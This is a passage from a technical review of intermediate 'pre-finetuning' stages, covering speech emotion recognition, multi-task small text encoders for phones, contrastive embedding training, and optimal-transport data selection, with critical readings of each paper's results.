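Training on transcription first scored about two points higher than training on emotion alone and one point higher than joint training. IEMOCAP is the only labelled data mentioned in the paper, so the model apparently learned to transcribe the same recordings it later classified. If so, the gain came from adding transcripts as labels rather than from more speech.

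The one-point advantage of separate stages is less certain. The sampling error on 5,531 utterances is about 0.6 points, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between seeds. It is also unclear about whether emotion or the extra tasks had a weight of 0.1 in joint training, so readers can't judge how well Gao and colleagues tuned the joint training.

The gender result is a clear case of negative transfer. Training the model to tell men's voices from women's helped slightly when done alongside emotion training, but lowered the score by almost eight points when done as a separate first stage. The gender task depends largely on pitch, so training on it may do little to preserve what the encoder has learned about other differences between voices. The design probably made the loss worse, because the gender stage changed all 12 layers and four of them were then frozen, so the emotion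 stage could not correct them.

The direct link was meant to keep information about gender in the lower layers while the upper layers specialised in transcription. It added 1.6 points, but it changed the architecture as well as the training order. In the group's later work, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2024) added adapters to the two-stage method in *Enhancing Two-Stage Finetuning for Speech Emotion Recognition Using Adapters*, while the system in *Multi-attribute Learning for Multi-level Emotion Recognition from Speech* learns transcription and emotion at the same time.

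A broader comparison gives less support to transcription as a first stage. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-FT*, trained HuBERT, a speech model about the size of Wav2Vec2.0, on one of several tasks. They then froze the encoder and trained a new emotion classifier on IEMOCAP. They also tried averaging the trained weights θ′ with the original weights θ₀ before the last step:

θ_new = 0.75 θ₀ + 0.25 θ′.

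| First stage | Emotion accuracy, trained weights | Emotion accuracy, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | – |
| Transcribing talks | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| Transcribing audiobooks | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| Transcribing audiobooks into speech sounds | 63.1 | 65.8 |
| Classifying speech sounds | 61.3 | 65.5 |
| Identifying audiobook readers | 59.5 | 65.5 |
| Identifying celebrities | 60.3 | 66.0 |
| Emotion in CREMA-D, acted English speech | 64.7 | 65.6 |

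Without averaging, six of the seven first stages lowered accuracy, and the two speaker tasks lowered it most, which fits the gender result. Even training on CREMA-D, another emotion corpus, did not help. It has only about 6.5 hours of training speech, from actors repeating a few sentences, and Chen and Yu also gained little from their smaller corpora.

Transcription did worse here than in the Kyoto experiment, perhaps because the frozen encoder could not adapt to emotion afterwards, or because it learned from talks and audiobooks instead of emotional conversations. Averaging turned every loss into a gain. Several gains are within sampling error, but the 2.8-point gain from transcribing talks is not. Lin and colleagues found that averaging brings the encoder's output closer to that of the original model, so forgetting was probably part of the problem with the plain first stage.

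### Larger emotion corpora and a new language

More recent work has mostly kept emotion as the pre-finetuning task and used more data. In *PUNSER*, Hayashizaki, Nose and colleagues (2025) pre-finetuned XEUS, a large speech model, on about 155,600 utterances from ten emotion corpora, with 54% of the utterances coming from MSP-PODCAST. Some corpora label emotions by name and others rate them on scales such as pleasantness, so they computed the loss for each utterance only on the kinds of label it had.

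Hayashizaki and colleagues then froze XEUS and trained only the small output layers on each target corpus. On five corpora with named emotions, the average score rose from 0.514 for plain XEUS to 0.557. About 80% of that gain comes from EmoDB, a German corpus of 454 acted utterances, where accuracy rose from 61.7% to 81.1%. On SAVEE, another small acted corpus, accuracy fell from 48.5% to 46.5%.

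The advantage grew when they cut the target data to as little as 1%. Without any target training, the pre-finetuned model averaged 0.426, close to the 0.448 that plain XEUS reached with half the target data. However, the comparison favours pre-finetuning because the pre-finetuned model started with output layers already trained on emotion labels, while the baseline had to learn its own from the few target examples. The experiment also did not vary the number of corpora, so it leaves open the question raised by Chen and Yu's averages.

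Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) give the clearest recent evidence that one corpus can be enough, in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*. They trained WavLM Large, a speech model with 316 million weights, first on 104 hours of MSP-PODCAST and then on between one and 20 hours of Taiwanese Mandarin. They trained the baseline only on the Mandarin. Both models predicted ratings of arousal (how excited the speaker sounds), valence (how positive) and dominance (how much in control). Each result is an average over five seeds.

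With one or two hours of Mandarin, the English stage significantly improved predictions of all three ratings on the test set. For arousal, the English stage followed by ten hours of Mandarin gave a correlation of 0.624 with the human ratings, compared with 0.606 for 100 hours of Mandarin alone. A stricter measure, which also penalises predictions on the wrong scale, showed no difference. For valence, the model needed 20 hours of Mandarin after the English stage to match the 100-hour baseline (0.362 compared with 0.365). Predictions of dominance were poor throughout, with a correlation of only 0.130 even with 100 hours.

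The single source corpus was again MSP-PODCAST, and the Mandarin corpus follows the same annotation protocol, so the two datasets differ mainly in language. Even one hour of Mandarin contains 487 recordings, far more than Chen and Yu's 64. Halmai and Gosztolya also used another 22 hours of labelled Mandarin to choose the best version of each model.

*Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), a smaller study, mixed a second corpus into the training instead of using it in a separate stage. Adding 4,900 utterances from CREMA-D nearly doubled the training data for IEMOCAP but improved accuracy only modestly. The standard deviation across five test groups fell from 0.031 to 0.021. The paper presents this drop as the main benefit, but with only five groups it could easily be chance.

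### Putting the new speaker's examples in the prompt

In *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ihori, Yamane and colleagues (2025) also addressed the problem of new speakers, but without fine-tuning on them. They joined a speech encoder to a language model and recorded 800 Japanese speakers, each acting seven emotions. The training and test speakers read under the same conditions, so the experiment isolates the effect of a new person better than Chen and Yu's does.

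The model first learned to name the emotion in a single recording, then to do so with up to seven labelled recordings of the same speaker in its prompt, following the method of MetaICL. On new speakers, average accuracy was 66.4% with no examples, 69.8% with one and 75.7% with seven, one for each emotion. A model trained only on the first step scored 67.5% without examples, so the second step lowered accuracy by about one point in that case.

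The training tasks had to resemble the later use. A model trained only on seven-example tasks reached 76.4% when given seven examples but only 56.3% when given one. A model trained only on neutral recordings stayed at about 64% however many examples of different emotions it received. These figures aren't comparable with Chen and Yu's, because choosing among seven emotions is harder than answering yes or no, and the middle stage used 643 speakers from the same collection as the test.

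General speech language models still need labelled emotion data. In *VoxEmo* (2026), Zhang, Chou and colleagues tested two open models with about seven billion weights on 35 emotion corpora. Without fine-tuning, both scored below conventional supervised models on all 30 corpora where a comparison was possible. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio, the better of the two, was competitive mainly where data was plentiful. It beat the conventional models on seven of the 11 corpora with at least 5,000 utterances, but on none of the nine with fewer than 1,000.

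## Two task types that interfere: small text models for phones

Many phone apps need to process text, but phones have little memory for language models. One app might look for names and dates in an email to create a calendar event, while another sorts messages by topic. In *Multi-Task Pre-Finetuning of Lightweight Transformer Encoders for Text Classification and NER*, Zhu and colleagues at Samsung describe a system in which the operating system holds one small encoder that all apps share, and each app supplies either a linear classifier or a LoRA adapter for its own task. New apps appear after the phone is sold, so the encoder has to be a good starting point for tasks its makers can't foresee.

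LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. In MiniLM, one of the two encoders that Zhu and colleagues tested, an attention matrix has 384 × 384 = 147,456 weights. With 32 columns in B and 32 rows in A, the two thin matrices together have 24,576 weights, a sixth as many.

The shared encoder must support both named entity recognition, which labels individual words, and text classification, which labels whole texts. In the 29-task comparison, training on only the wrong group of tasks seriously hurt performance. Zhu and colleagues examined how much the two types still interfere when one encoder is trained for both. They tested MiniLM, with 33 million weights, and DistilBERT, with 67 million, on five entity datasets and 16 classification datasets.

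### Entity labels from a larger model

Labelling entities by hand is expensive, so the entity stage relies on a larger model called NuNER. To build this model, *NuNER* (Bogdanov, Constantin and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to mark every entity or idea it could find in sentences from the web and name each one's type without a fixed list. The resulting dataset has a million sentences, with 4.38 million annotations and 200,000 concepts, such as "NFL player". In a check of 100 examples, more than 95% of the concepts were sensible, though GPT-3.5 had missed many entities.

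They then trained RoBERTa alongside a second encoder that turned concept names into vectors. Training moved each word's vector towards the vectors of its own concepts and away from those of the other concepts in the batch. Afterwards they discarded the second encoder.

Pre-finetuning helped most when there were very few labels. Bogdanov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a linear layer on between k and 2k annotations of each entity type. Pre-finetuning raised macro F1, averaged over four datasets, from 24.5 to 39.4 for k = 1, from 52.6 to 64.8 for k = 8, and from 65.4 to 71.5 for k = 64. Pre-finetuning on 1,000 annotated sentences instead of a million still gave 60.3 for k = 8, which was most of the gain. The variety of concepts mattered more than the variety of text. In a sample of 100,000 sentences, keeping only the four most common concepts gave 59.4 and keeping all 80,000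 gave 63.4, while annotated Wikipedia text worked about as well as text from the wider web.

Zhu and colleagues argue that their smaller encoders lack the capacity to learn in the same way as NuNER. They replaced its training with a simpler exercise:

1. Run NuNER over the 24.4 million words of its training text and save a vector for each word.
2. Sort the vectors into 200 clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each vector to the cluster whose average is nearest.
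3. Use the number of a word's cluster as its label.
4. Train the small encoder, with a linear classifier on top, to predict these labels.

These are called pseudo-labels because no person assigned them and the clusters have no names. Zhu and colleagues tried between 50 and 1,000 clusters and several batch sizes, and kept the values that gave the best results on the target tasks. They don't mention using separate data to choose these values, so the entity results may be slightly inflated.

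### Contrastive training on text pairs

The classification stage uses no class labels either. Zhu and colleagues collected about 895 million pairs of related texts, such as duplicate questions, captions of the same photo, and news articles with their summaries. The encoder turns each text into a single vector by averaging its word vectors, and then scales the result to length 1. For a batch B of pairs with vectors zᵢ and zᵢ⁺, the loss is

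L = −(1/|B|) Σᵢ ln [ exp(zᵢ·zᵢ⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ⁺/τ) ].

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right partner for text i among all the second texts in the batch. With 1,024 pairs in a batch, each text has one right partner and 1,023 wrong ones, so giving them all equal probability produces a loss of ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9. The loss falls when the two texts of a pair move closer together or when unrelated texts move apart. The temperature τ, here 0.05, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. A candidate whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another's is e² (about seven) times as probable.

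Training lasted 100,000 updates and covered about 102 million pairs, so the model saw at most a ninth of the collection. Each batch came from a single dataset, which worked better than drawing pairs at random from all of them. MUPPET had done better with mixed batches, but in contrastive training the other pairs in the batch supply the wrong answers, and telling a duplicate question from a photo caption is too easy to teach the model much. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025), in *EmbeddingGemma*, give the same reason for training a small Google model on single-dataset batches.

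### Each stage helps one type and hurts the other

The table gives average scores for MiniLM after fine-tuning on the full target datasets.

| Middle stage | Entities (F1) | Classification (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 55.1 |
| Entity stage | 77.1 | 53.9 |
| Classification stage | 74.6 | 63.9 |

The entity stage raised scores on all five entity datasets, by 0.3 to 1.1 points. The classification stage lowered all five, with the largest loss, 3.8 points, on CrossNER, which has 39 entity types. On the classification datasets, the entity stage lowered 11 of the 16 scores but raised accuracy on ArXiv, a set of scientific papers, by 5.8 points. The classification stage lowered four of the 16, and about 70% of its net gain came from four datasets, led by ArXiv (33.7 to 63.0) and the IMDB film reviews (58.6 to 85.7).

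The gains of 0.7 and 8.8 points are not directly comparable because the two tests used different fine-tuning methods. For entities, Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters in every layer, so fine-tuning could make up for a poor starting point. For classification, they froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on the averaged word vectors. MiniLM had not been trained to represent a whole text in one vector before the contrastive stage, and with the encoder frozen it couldn't learn to do so later. DistilBERT gained less on classification, rising from 60.5 to 64.4.

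With only 10% of the target data, MiniLM's published gain on entity recognition grows to 8.4 points (from 47.3 to 55.7). But the paper's scores for the five datasets average 54.7, not 55.7, so the gain should be 7.4 points. Three-quarters of that comes from two datasets, CrossNER and MIT Restaurant, which contains spoken-style restaurant queries. On CoNLL, the news dataset, the gain is only 0.8 points. DistilBERT's average rises by about five points.

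Part of this larger gain may come from an undertrained baseline. Zhu and colleagues report fine-tuning for a fixed 40 passes through the data. If they kept that setting, a tenth of the data also meant a tenth of the updates. Mosbach and colleagues had found that many failures on small datasets disappeared when the number of updates wasn't reduced along with the data.

### Why the stages interfere

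Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause in the encoder's vectors. For entity recognition, the encoder should give similar vectors to all names of the same type, because the classifier must give them the same label. To see how this affects the vectors of whole sentences, they replaced each name in the CoNLL test sentences with a random name of the same type, such as "Slovenia" with "Iran". As a model was being trained on entity recognition, its vectors for the original and altered sentences became more similar.

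This is limited evidence for their conclusion that different sentences come to look similar. The sentences differed only in their names, and a model that sorts texts by topic or sentiment can often ignore which person or country a text mentions, so the experiment doesn't show that sentences with different meanings also moved closer together. Zhu and colleagues also trained this model on CoNLL's own labels instead of the pseudo-labels, so they did not measure the effect in the stage that had lowered the classification scores.

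The cosine similarity between the vectors of words in the same sentence, averaged over 2,000 examples, rose throughout the contrastive training in the classification stage. An entity classifier has to tell "Slovenia" from the words around it, which is harder when their vectors are alike.

The averaging step helps to explain this. If a sentence has n word vectors hᵢ and their average is s, then

∂L/∂hᵢ = (1/n) ∂L/∂s,

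which is the same for every i. At the encoder's output, the loss therefore pushes all the words of a sentence in the same direction, and nothing in it preserves the differences between them.

Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed (2022), in *On Isotropy, Contextualization and Learning Dynamics of Contrastive-based Sentence Representation Learning*, had already found this pattern in two other encoders, MPNet and a six-layer MiniLM. In MPNet, contrastive training raised the cosine similarity between a word's vector and the average vector for its sentence to 0.83, even after they subtracted the similarity between random words. The increase was largest in the last layer. They suggest that the vectors of less important words become more like those of important words because the average of all the vectors must match the paired text.

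Public models show the same interference to different degrees. all-MiniLM, a version of MiniLM that other developers trained contrastively, scored 13.1 points higher than plain MiniLM on classification and 1.9 lower on entity recognition. NuNER scored 0.7 points higher than RoBERTa on entity recognition and 0.6 lower on classification, a loss small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that contrastive training hurts entity recognition is stronger than the evidence that entity training hurts classification. Neither similarity measurement proves what causes the interference, since pre-finetuning could also have made the encoder forget other things that the target tasks needed.

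### Separate adapters on a shared encoder

Installing two encoders on a phone would avoid the interference but take twice the memory. Zhu and colleagues instead trained one encoder on both objectives and added two sets of LoRA adapters to its last two layers. The entity loss updates one set and the classification loss updates the other, while both losses update the encoder, which LoRA normally freezes.

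After this stage, the encoder stays in the operating system and each app receives the adapter for its type of task. An app that identifies entities trains its adapter further, while an app that classifies text leaves its adapter unchanged and trains only a linear classifier.

In the table below, the 10% columns are averages of the individual scores in the paper.

| Middle stage | MiniLM: entities | MiniLM: entities, 10% | MiniLM: classification | DistilBERT: entities | DistilBERT: entities, 10% | DistilBERT: classification |
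|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 47.3 | 55.1 | 76.9 | 50.8 | 60.5 |
| Separate models | 77.1 | 54.7 | 63.9 | 77.7 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Joint training | 76.4 | 52.2 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 53.7 | 64.0 |
| Joint training with adapters | 77.1 | 55.9 | 63.9 | 77.6 | 55.7 | 64.4 |

Plain joint training kept nearly all of the classification gain and did not lower the entity scores below the baseline. With full data, the adapters added only 0.7 points on entities and 0.3 on classification for MiniLM, and 0.4 on each for DistilBERT. Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars, so readers can't tell whether the methods would rank in the same order in another run. In Choshen and colleagues' seed experiment, averages varied by more than four points.

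Some evidence supports a real difference. With both encoders, the adapters did better than plain joint training on all five entity datasets. The gap was also wider with 10% of the data, at 3.7 points for MiniLM and 2.0 for DistilBERT. But most of MiniLM's 3.7 points came from MIT Restaurant, where the score rose from 35.3 to 47.2, and DistilBERT gained only 0.8 points on the same dataset.

The comparison with separate models has another weakness. For MiniLM, the separate model and the adapter version have published classification scores that match to the first decimal place on all 16 datasets. Two different training runs would be very unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The DistilBERT averages still suggest that the adapters come close to separate models.

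Zhu and colleagues also tried PCGrad, a method that removes the part of one task's gradient that opposes another's. It changed the averages by at most 0.2 points. Freezing MiniLM and training only adapters in all layers gave 76.6 on entities and 62.4 on classification, so updating the shared encoder helped. Putting the new adapters in more than the last two layers lowered the pre-finetuning loss but worsened the entity results. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that contrastive training changes the last layer most, though Zhu and colleagues suspect that entity apps adapt better when more of their adapters start from random values.

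Other developers have given different tasks their own weights or their own training stages. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) describes jina-embeddings-v3, which has 570 million weights and separate LoRA adapters for retrieval, clustering, classification and text matching. All four need one vector per text, so the conflict is probably milder than on Samsung's phones. The biomedical model in *MOSAIC* (2025) first learns from predicting hidden words and from text pairs together, then from pairs alone, because the joint stage may weaken its ability to tell sentences apart. Ending with text pairs would suit a search engine better than a phone that also has to recognise names.

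### Contrastive pre-finetuning in embedding models

Contrastive pre-finetuning is now common in embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. *Gecko* (2024) used the name for training on titles and body texts from web pages. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) describes the standard pipeline as a large, loosely supervised contrastive stage followed by supervised fine-tuning, and *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) splits the fine-tuning into two stages. Unlike in most earlier experiments, the fine-tuning also covers many tasks and usually keeps the contrastive loss, so it differs from pre-finetuning mainly in the amount and quality of its data.

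EmbeddingGemma, with 308 million weights, is small enough for a phone. It processed 314 billion word pieces in pre-finetuning and 20 billion in fine-tuning. Schechter Vera and colleagues used large batches of noisy pairs in the first stage. They used cleaner data in the second and added hard negatives, which are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one.

Pre-finetuning's contribution to the finished model is less clear. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a larger Google model scored 30.6 on a multilingual benchmark before any contrastive training, 48.9 after pre-finetuning and 68.3 when finished. It gives no result for a model that skipped pre-finetuning. Fine-tuning alone might have recovered much of the 18-point gain, since it also teaches the model to produce useful vectors.

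In *REZE*, Lee, Lee and colleagues at PwC Korea (2026) made the missing comparison with direct fine-tuning for a second such stage. They further trained four finished embedding models on a mixture of tasks from finance, programming or chemistry, leaving out the target dataset. They then fine-tuned on 100, 500 or 1,000 target examples and averaged three runs. The extra stage produced a worse score than direct fine-tuning in 26 of the 36 combinations of model, field and data size. The worst case was Qwen3-Embedding on programming tasks with 500 examples, where the score fell from 0.44 to 0.12. GTE, however, improved in seven of its nine combinations.

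These models had already been through large-scale contrastive training, so they had less to gain from more of it, as with T-Few's second pass over its training tasks. The set-up may also have made the losses worse. The learning rate was five times Samsung's, and each batch had only eight examples per device, so the model could compare each text with at most seven wrong answers, compared with 1,023 in Samsung's experiment.

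Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to the vectors changing in ways that reflect the individual datasets instead of the field they share. Their remedy, REZE, first runs the original model on all the pairs and finds the directions in which the datasets' average vectors differ most. It then shrinks those differences to produce a target vector for each pair, and adds a penalty to the contrastive loss when the model's vectors point away from the target. With this penalty, the extra stage beat direct fine-tuning in 31 of the 36 combinations. The main comparison doesn't include a version that only keeps the vectors near their original values, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing differences between datasets and how much from limiting change in general.

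## Unlabelled text chosen to move a model towards its target

The middle stages described so far mostly need labelled tasks, or at least pairs of related texts, but unlabelled text is easier to get. Someone with 500 labelled medical abstracts can find millions of unlabelled ones and train the model on them, with the same objective as in pre-training, before fine-tuning on the 500. The difficulty is deciding which text to use.

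### The target's domain and the target's own text

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tried two choices with the base RoBERTa, which kept predicting hidden words in both:

- **Domain-adaptive pre-training** uses a large corpus from the target's field. The four corpora were biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews, with 2.1 to 8.1 billion word pieces each. Training took 12,500 updates, about one pass.
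- **Task-adaptive pre-training** uses only the texts in the target's training set, without their labels. Training made 100 passes and hid different words each time.

They fine-tuned the resulting models on two classification tasks per domain, with five seeds. As a control, they also trained RoBERTa on an unrelated domain, such as news for the computer science tasks. They reported F1 scores.

| Target | Labelled examples | No middle stage | Unrelated domain | Own domain | Own task text | Domain, then task text |
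|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 4,169 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| RCT (parts of medical abstracts) | 180,000 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| ACL-ARC (reasons for citing a paper) | 1,688 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| SciERC (relations between scientific terms) | 3,219 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Hyperpartisan (one-sided news) | 515 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
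| AG News (topics) | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness (product reviews) | 115,251 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 20,000 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

Training on the right domain raised the average test score by 2.75 points, but more than half of that gain comes from ACL-ARC, which has only 139 test examples. On the development sets, the average rose by 0.55 points, and the Hyperpartisan score fell by 4.9. These two targets account for nearly all of the difference between the test and development results. Without them, the domain stage raised the average by 1.3 points on the test sets and 1.2 on the development sets, and the task stage raised it by 1.3 and 1.1. A little over one point is therefore a safer estimate of the gain from either stage.

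The control rules out extra training on arbitrary text as the main cause of the gains. Training on unrelated text lowered five of the eight scores and left one unchanged. It raised both computer science scores, however, so some of the large gain on ACL-ARC may not depend on the text being about computer science.

The domain stage helped least when RoBERTa had already been trained on similar text. Its pre-training data included news, and further training on news made it slightly worse at predicting hidden words in news articles and left its AG News score unchanged. Biomedical and computer science papers share the least vocabulary with the pre-training text, and scores rose by more than two points on three of the four tasks from those fields.

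Task-adaptive pre-training is about 60 times faster than the domain stage, but its benefit is narrow. RoBERTa scored 80.4 on ChemProt after training on the text of RCT, another biomedical task, compared with 81.9 when fine-tuned directly.

### Finding more text like the target's

A small training set also leaves little text for the task stage. When Gururangan and colleagues cut RCT to 500 labelled examples, training on those 500 texts raised the score only from 79.3 to 79.8. Adding the rest of RCT's training texts, without labels, raised it to 83.4. Training on the whole biomedical corpus, which has over 100 times as many documents, gave 82.5.

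Few users have such a collection, so Gururangan and colleagues also searched the domain corpus for similar text. They turned a million sentences into vectors and took the nearest neighbours of each sentence in the task. The score on the small RCT was 80.8 with 50 neighbours per sentence and 81.7 with 500. Using 50 random sentences instead gave 80.6, so most of the gain from 50 neighbours came from having more biomedical text rather than from its similarity to the task. Neighbours beat random sentences by 1.4 points on ChemProt and 1.0 on ACL-ARC.

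Two later works give mixed support. *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) found that academic text about climate was the best corpus for climate tasks and that adding broader sources didn't help. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which reports tests on 16 tasks, concludes that training on task text alone may not be most effective. It proposes adding prompt templates and true or guessed labels to the text, which makes this stage more like pre-finetuning on labelled data.

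### Matching the target or correcting the shortfall

Nearest-neighbour search looks for text that resembles the target. Kang, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Get More for Less*, argue that this wastes part of a small budget, because some of that text covers what the model already learned in pre-training. They call the middle stage "pre-fine-tuning" and describe the model after it as if it had learned from a mixture,

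λU + (1 − λ)P,

where P is the distribution of the pre-training text, U that of the selected text, and λ the weight of the new text, which is small when training is short. The aim is to bring this mixture, and not U alone, close to the target.

They measure closeness by optimal transport, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Movement is the share of text moved multiplied by the distance it moves. In an invented example, a model's pre-training text is 90% sport and 10% law, while its target is half sport and half law. If the distance between the two topics is 1, 40% of the text must move from sport to law, which is a movement of 0.40. The table shows what three selections achieve when λ is 10%.

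| Selected text | Law in the mixture | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same as pre-training (10% law) | 10% | 0.40 |
| Matched to the target (50% law) | 14% | 0.36 |
| Law only | 19% | 0.31 |

Selecting only law reduces the distance by 0.09, more than twice as much as matching the target. But matching works better when the new text has more weight. With λ at 80%, selecting only law makes the mixture 82% law and leaves a distance of 0.32, while matching leaves 0.08.

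At λ = 100%, which corresponds to training from scratch, matching the target is exactly right. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a consistent result. Models trained from scratch on text similar to benchmark questions needed 55% as much computation as models trained on a strong general-purpose selection of web text. Matching a single benchmark often lowered scores on others.

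### Scoring each text by the gradient

Real text doesn't divide neatly into two topics, so Kang and colleagues turn each text into a vector and use the distances between vectors. If Cᵢⱼ is the distance from candidate text i to target text j, then

OT(S, R) = min Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼCᵢⱼ,

where S is the pool of candidates, R the target's training text, and πᵢⱼ the amount moved from i to j. The amounts must use up all of S and produce exactly R. The pool stands in for the pre-training text, which developers often keep private.

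The gradient gᵢ is the rate at which this distance changes when text i gains weight and the pool as a whole gives up the same amount. For small λ,

OT(λU + (1 − λ)S, R) ≈ OT(S, R) + λ Σᵢ uᵢgᵢ,

where uᵢ is the share of text i in the selection. The best selection therefore consists of the texts with the most negative gradients. In the example, g is −0.9 for law and +0.1 for sport. Selecting only law changes the distance by 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09, and an even split changes it by 0.1 × (−0.4) = −0.04, as in the table.

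Solving the transport problem once gives the gradients of all the texts, so the method needs no trial training runs to compare selections. With two million candidates, computing the vectors took about an hour on one GPU, and solving the problem took one to five minutes.

### Results without later fine-tuning

Kang and colleagues compared their method with two that select text similar to the target. One is a version of the nearest-neighbour search, and the other, DSIR, samples text whose words and word pairs match the target's.

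The differences were largest when they tested the model straight after the middle stage. In one experiment, they tried to make the smallest GPT-2 less abusive. They used 2,500 inoffensive texts as the target and selected training texts from web text like GPT-2's pre-training data. Before this training, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 67% of toxic prompts. Training on 20,000 texts chosen by the gradient cut this to 28%, compared with 44% for the texts an automatic detector rated least toxic, 58% for random texts and 63% for DSIR. Average accuracy on eight unrelated tasks fell from 42.2% to 40.8%.

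DSIR's poor result fits the shortfall argument. Most web text is probably inoffensive, so a sample matched to inoffensive text may contain little that would change the model.

The second experiment used GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, to sort AG News articles by topic without labelled examples. It scored 49.5% before the middle stage.

| Texts selected | Gradient | Nearest neighbours | DSIR |
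|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 53.5 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| 10,000 | 57.0 | 55.2 | 51.2 |
| 20,000 | 61.4 | 57.0 | 53.1 |
| 40,000 | 63.4 | 59.1 | 54.7 |

With 1,000 test articles, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the advantage is clear only in the last two rows. The gradient method picked mostly formal business news, which was rare in the pool but common in the target. Its vectors came from a small encoder fine-tuned on the target. An ordinary sentence encoder did almost as well, reaching 60.1% with 20,000 texts.

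The largest model, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion weights, improved on BoolQ from 51.1% to 57.7% after training on 40,000 texts. It reached 53.3% with texts chosen by DSIR and 51.2% with texts chosen by nearest neighbours. But always answering "yes" scores about 62% on BoolQ, so the gain may come from answering "yes" more often rather than from better reading.

### Results after fine-tuning on labels

Pre-fine-tuning is meant to prepare a model for labelled data. Kang and colleagues tested this only with BERT-base, which has 110 million weights. The table gives average scores on the eight tasks used by Gururangan and colleagues and on eight GLUE tasks.

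| Targets | Texts selected | Labelled examples | No middle stage | DSIR | Nearest neighbours | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain tasks | 150,000 | All | 82.7 | 83.0 | – | 83.8 |
| Domain tasks | 50,000 | Up to 5,000 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| GLUE | 50,000 | All | 82.4 | 83.3 | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| GLUE | 50,000 | Up to 5,000 | 75.3 | 78.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| GLUE | 20,000 | Up to 5,000 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 76.0 |

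The gradient method has the best average in every row, but its lead over the next-best method is at most 0.8 points. In the first row, more than half of the gain over no middle stage comes from ACL-ARC, and the Hyperpartisan score falls from 91.8 to 90.7. Training on random text from the right domain, with the same budget of about 38 million word pieces, gave an average of 83.1. That budget is a small fraction of what Gururangan and colleagues used, so the comparison doesn't show that careful selection beats domain-adaptive pre-training at full scale.

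The three-point gain on GLUE with 50,000 texts is doubtful. Most of it comes from RTE, which rose from 59.6 to 78.0. RTE's baseline was 76.2 in the experiment without the limit of 5,000, and its training set is too small for that limit to explain the difference. Kang and colleagues mention that their RTE and MRPC runs started from a BERT already trained on MNLI. The most likely explanation is that the lower baseline started from plain BERT, in which case most of the jump is the already known benefit of training on MNLI. The six targets other than RTE and MRPC gained about 0.7 points on average.

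### When the selection is optimal

Kang and colleagues prove that their selection minimises an upper bound on the model's error on the target, up to small approximation errors. The proof requires that:

- pre-training has reached a minimum of its own error;
- the middle stage is short and uses far less data than pre-training;
- the candidate pool has nearly the same distribution as the pre-training text;
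- the target's training examples are distributed like its test examples;
- the error changes only gradually from one text to a similar one.

The first two conditions are needed to treat the model as if it had learned from a mixture of old and new text. At a minimum of the pre-training error, the gradient of that error is zero, so a first step on the new text also moves the model towards lower error on both texts combined. After that step, the gradient on the old text is generally no longer zero, but training on new text alone does not include it. The longer the stage lasts, the more the model can forget, and the less accurately the mixture describes what it has learned.

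The experiments met the third condition only loosely, because BERT was pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, while the pool also included reviews, news and scientific papers. Before computing gradients, Kang and colleagues narrowed the pool to two million texts from the two sources closest to the target, so their method also involves some matching to the target. They argue that large text collections have enough in common for the theory to remain useful, but they exclude targets very different from the pre-training data, such as programming for a model trained only on English literature.

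The bound also applies to the model straight after the middle stage, before fine-tuning on labels, and a lower bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) derive a similar bound for labelled instructions and point out that close data can still fail if the selected examples are noisy or the pool lacks the skills the target requires.

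Their experiments with Llama 2 7B also raise doubts about choosing text by the distance between text vectors. They sorted instructions into ten bands by distance from the target and trained on 500 from each. Distance predicted the model's error on target examples poorly when the vectors came from a sentence encoder or from the model itself. It predicted the error well only when the vectors were built from the model's training gradients, which take much more computation.

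Another problem is that the approximation scores each text separately, so many near-duplicates of one useful text can all rank highly. *TSDS* (2024), which also uses optimal transport, balances closeness to the target against variety and gives less weight to near-duplicates.

### Keeping some of the old text

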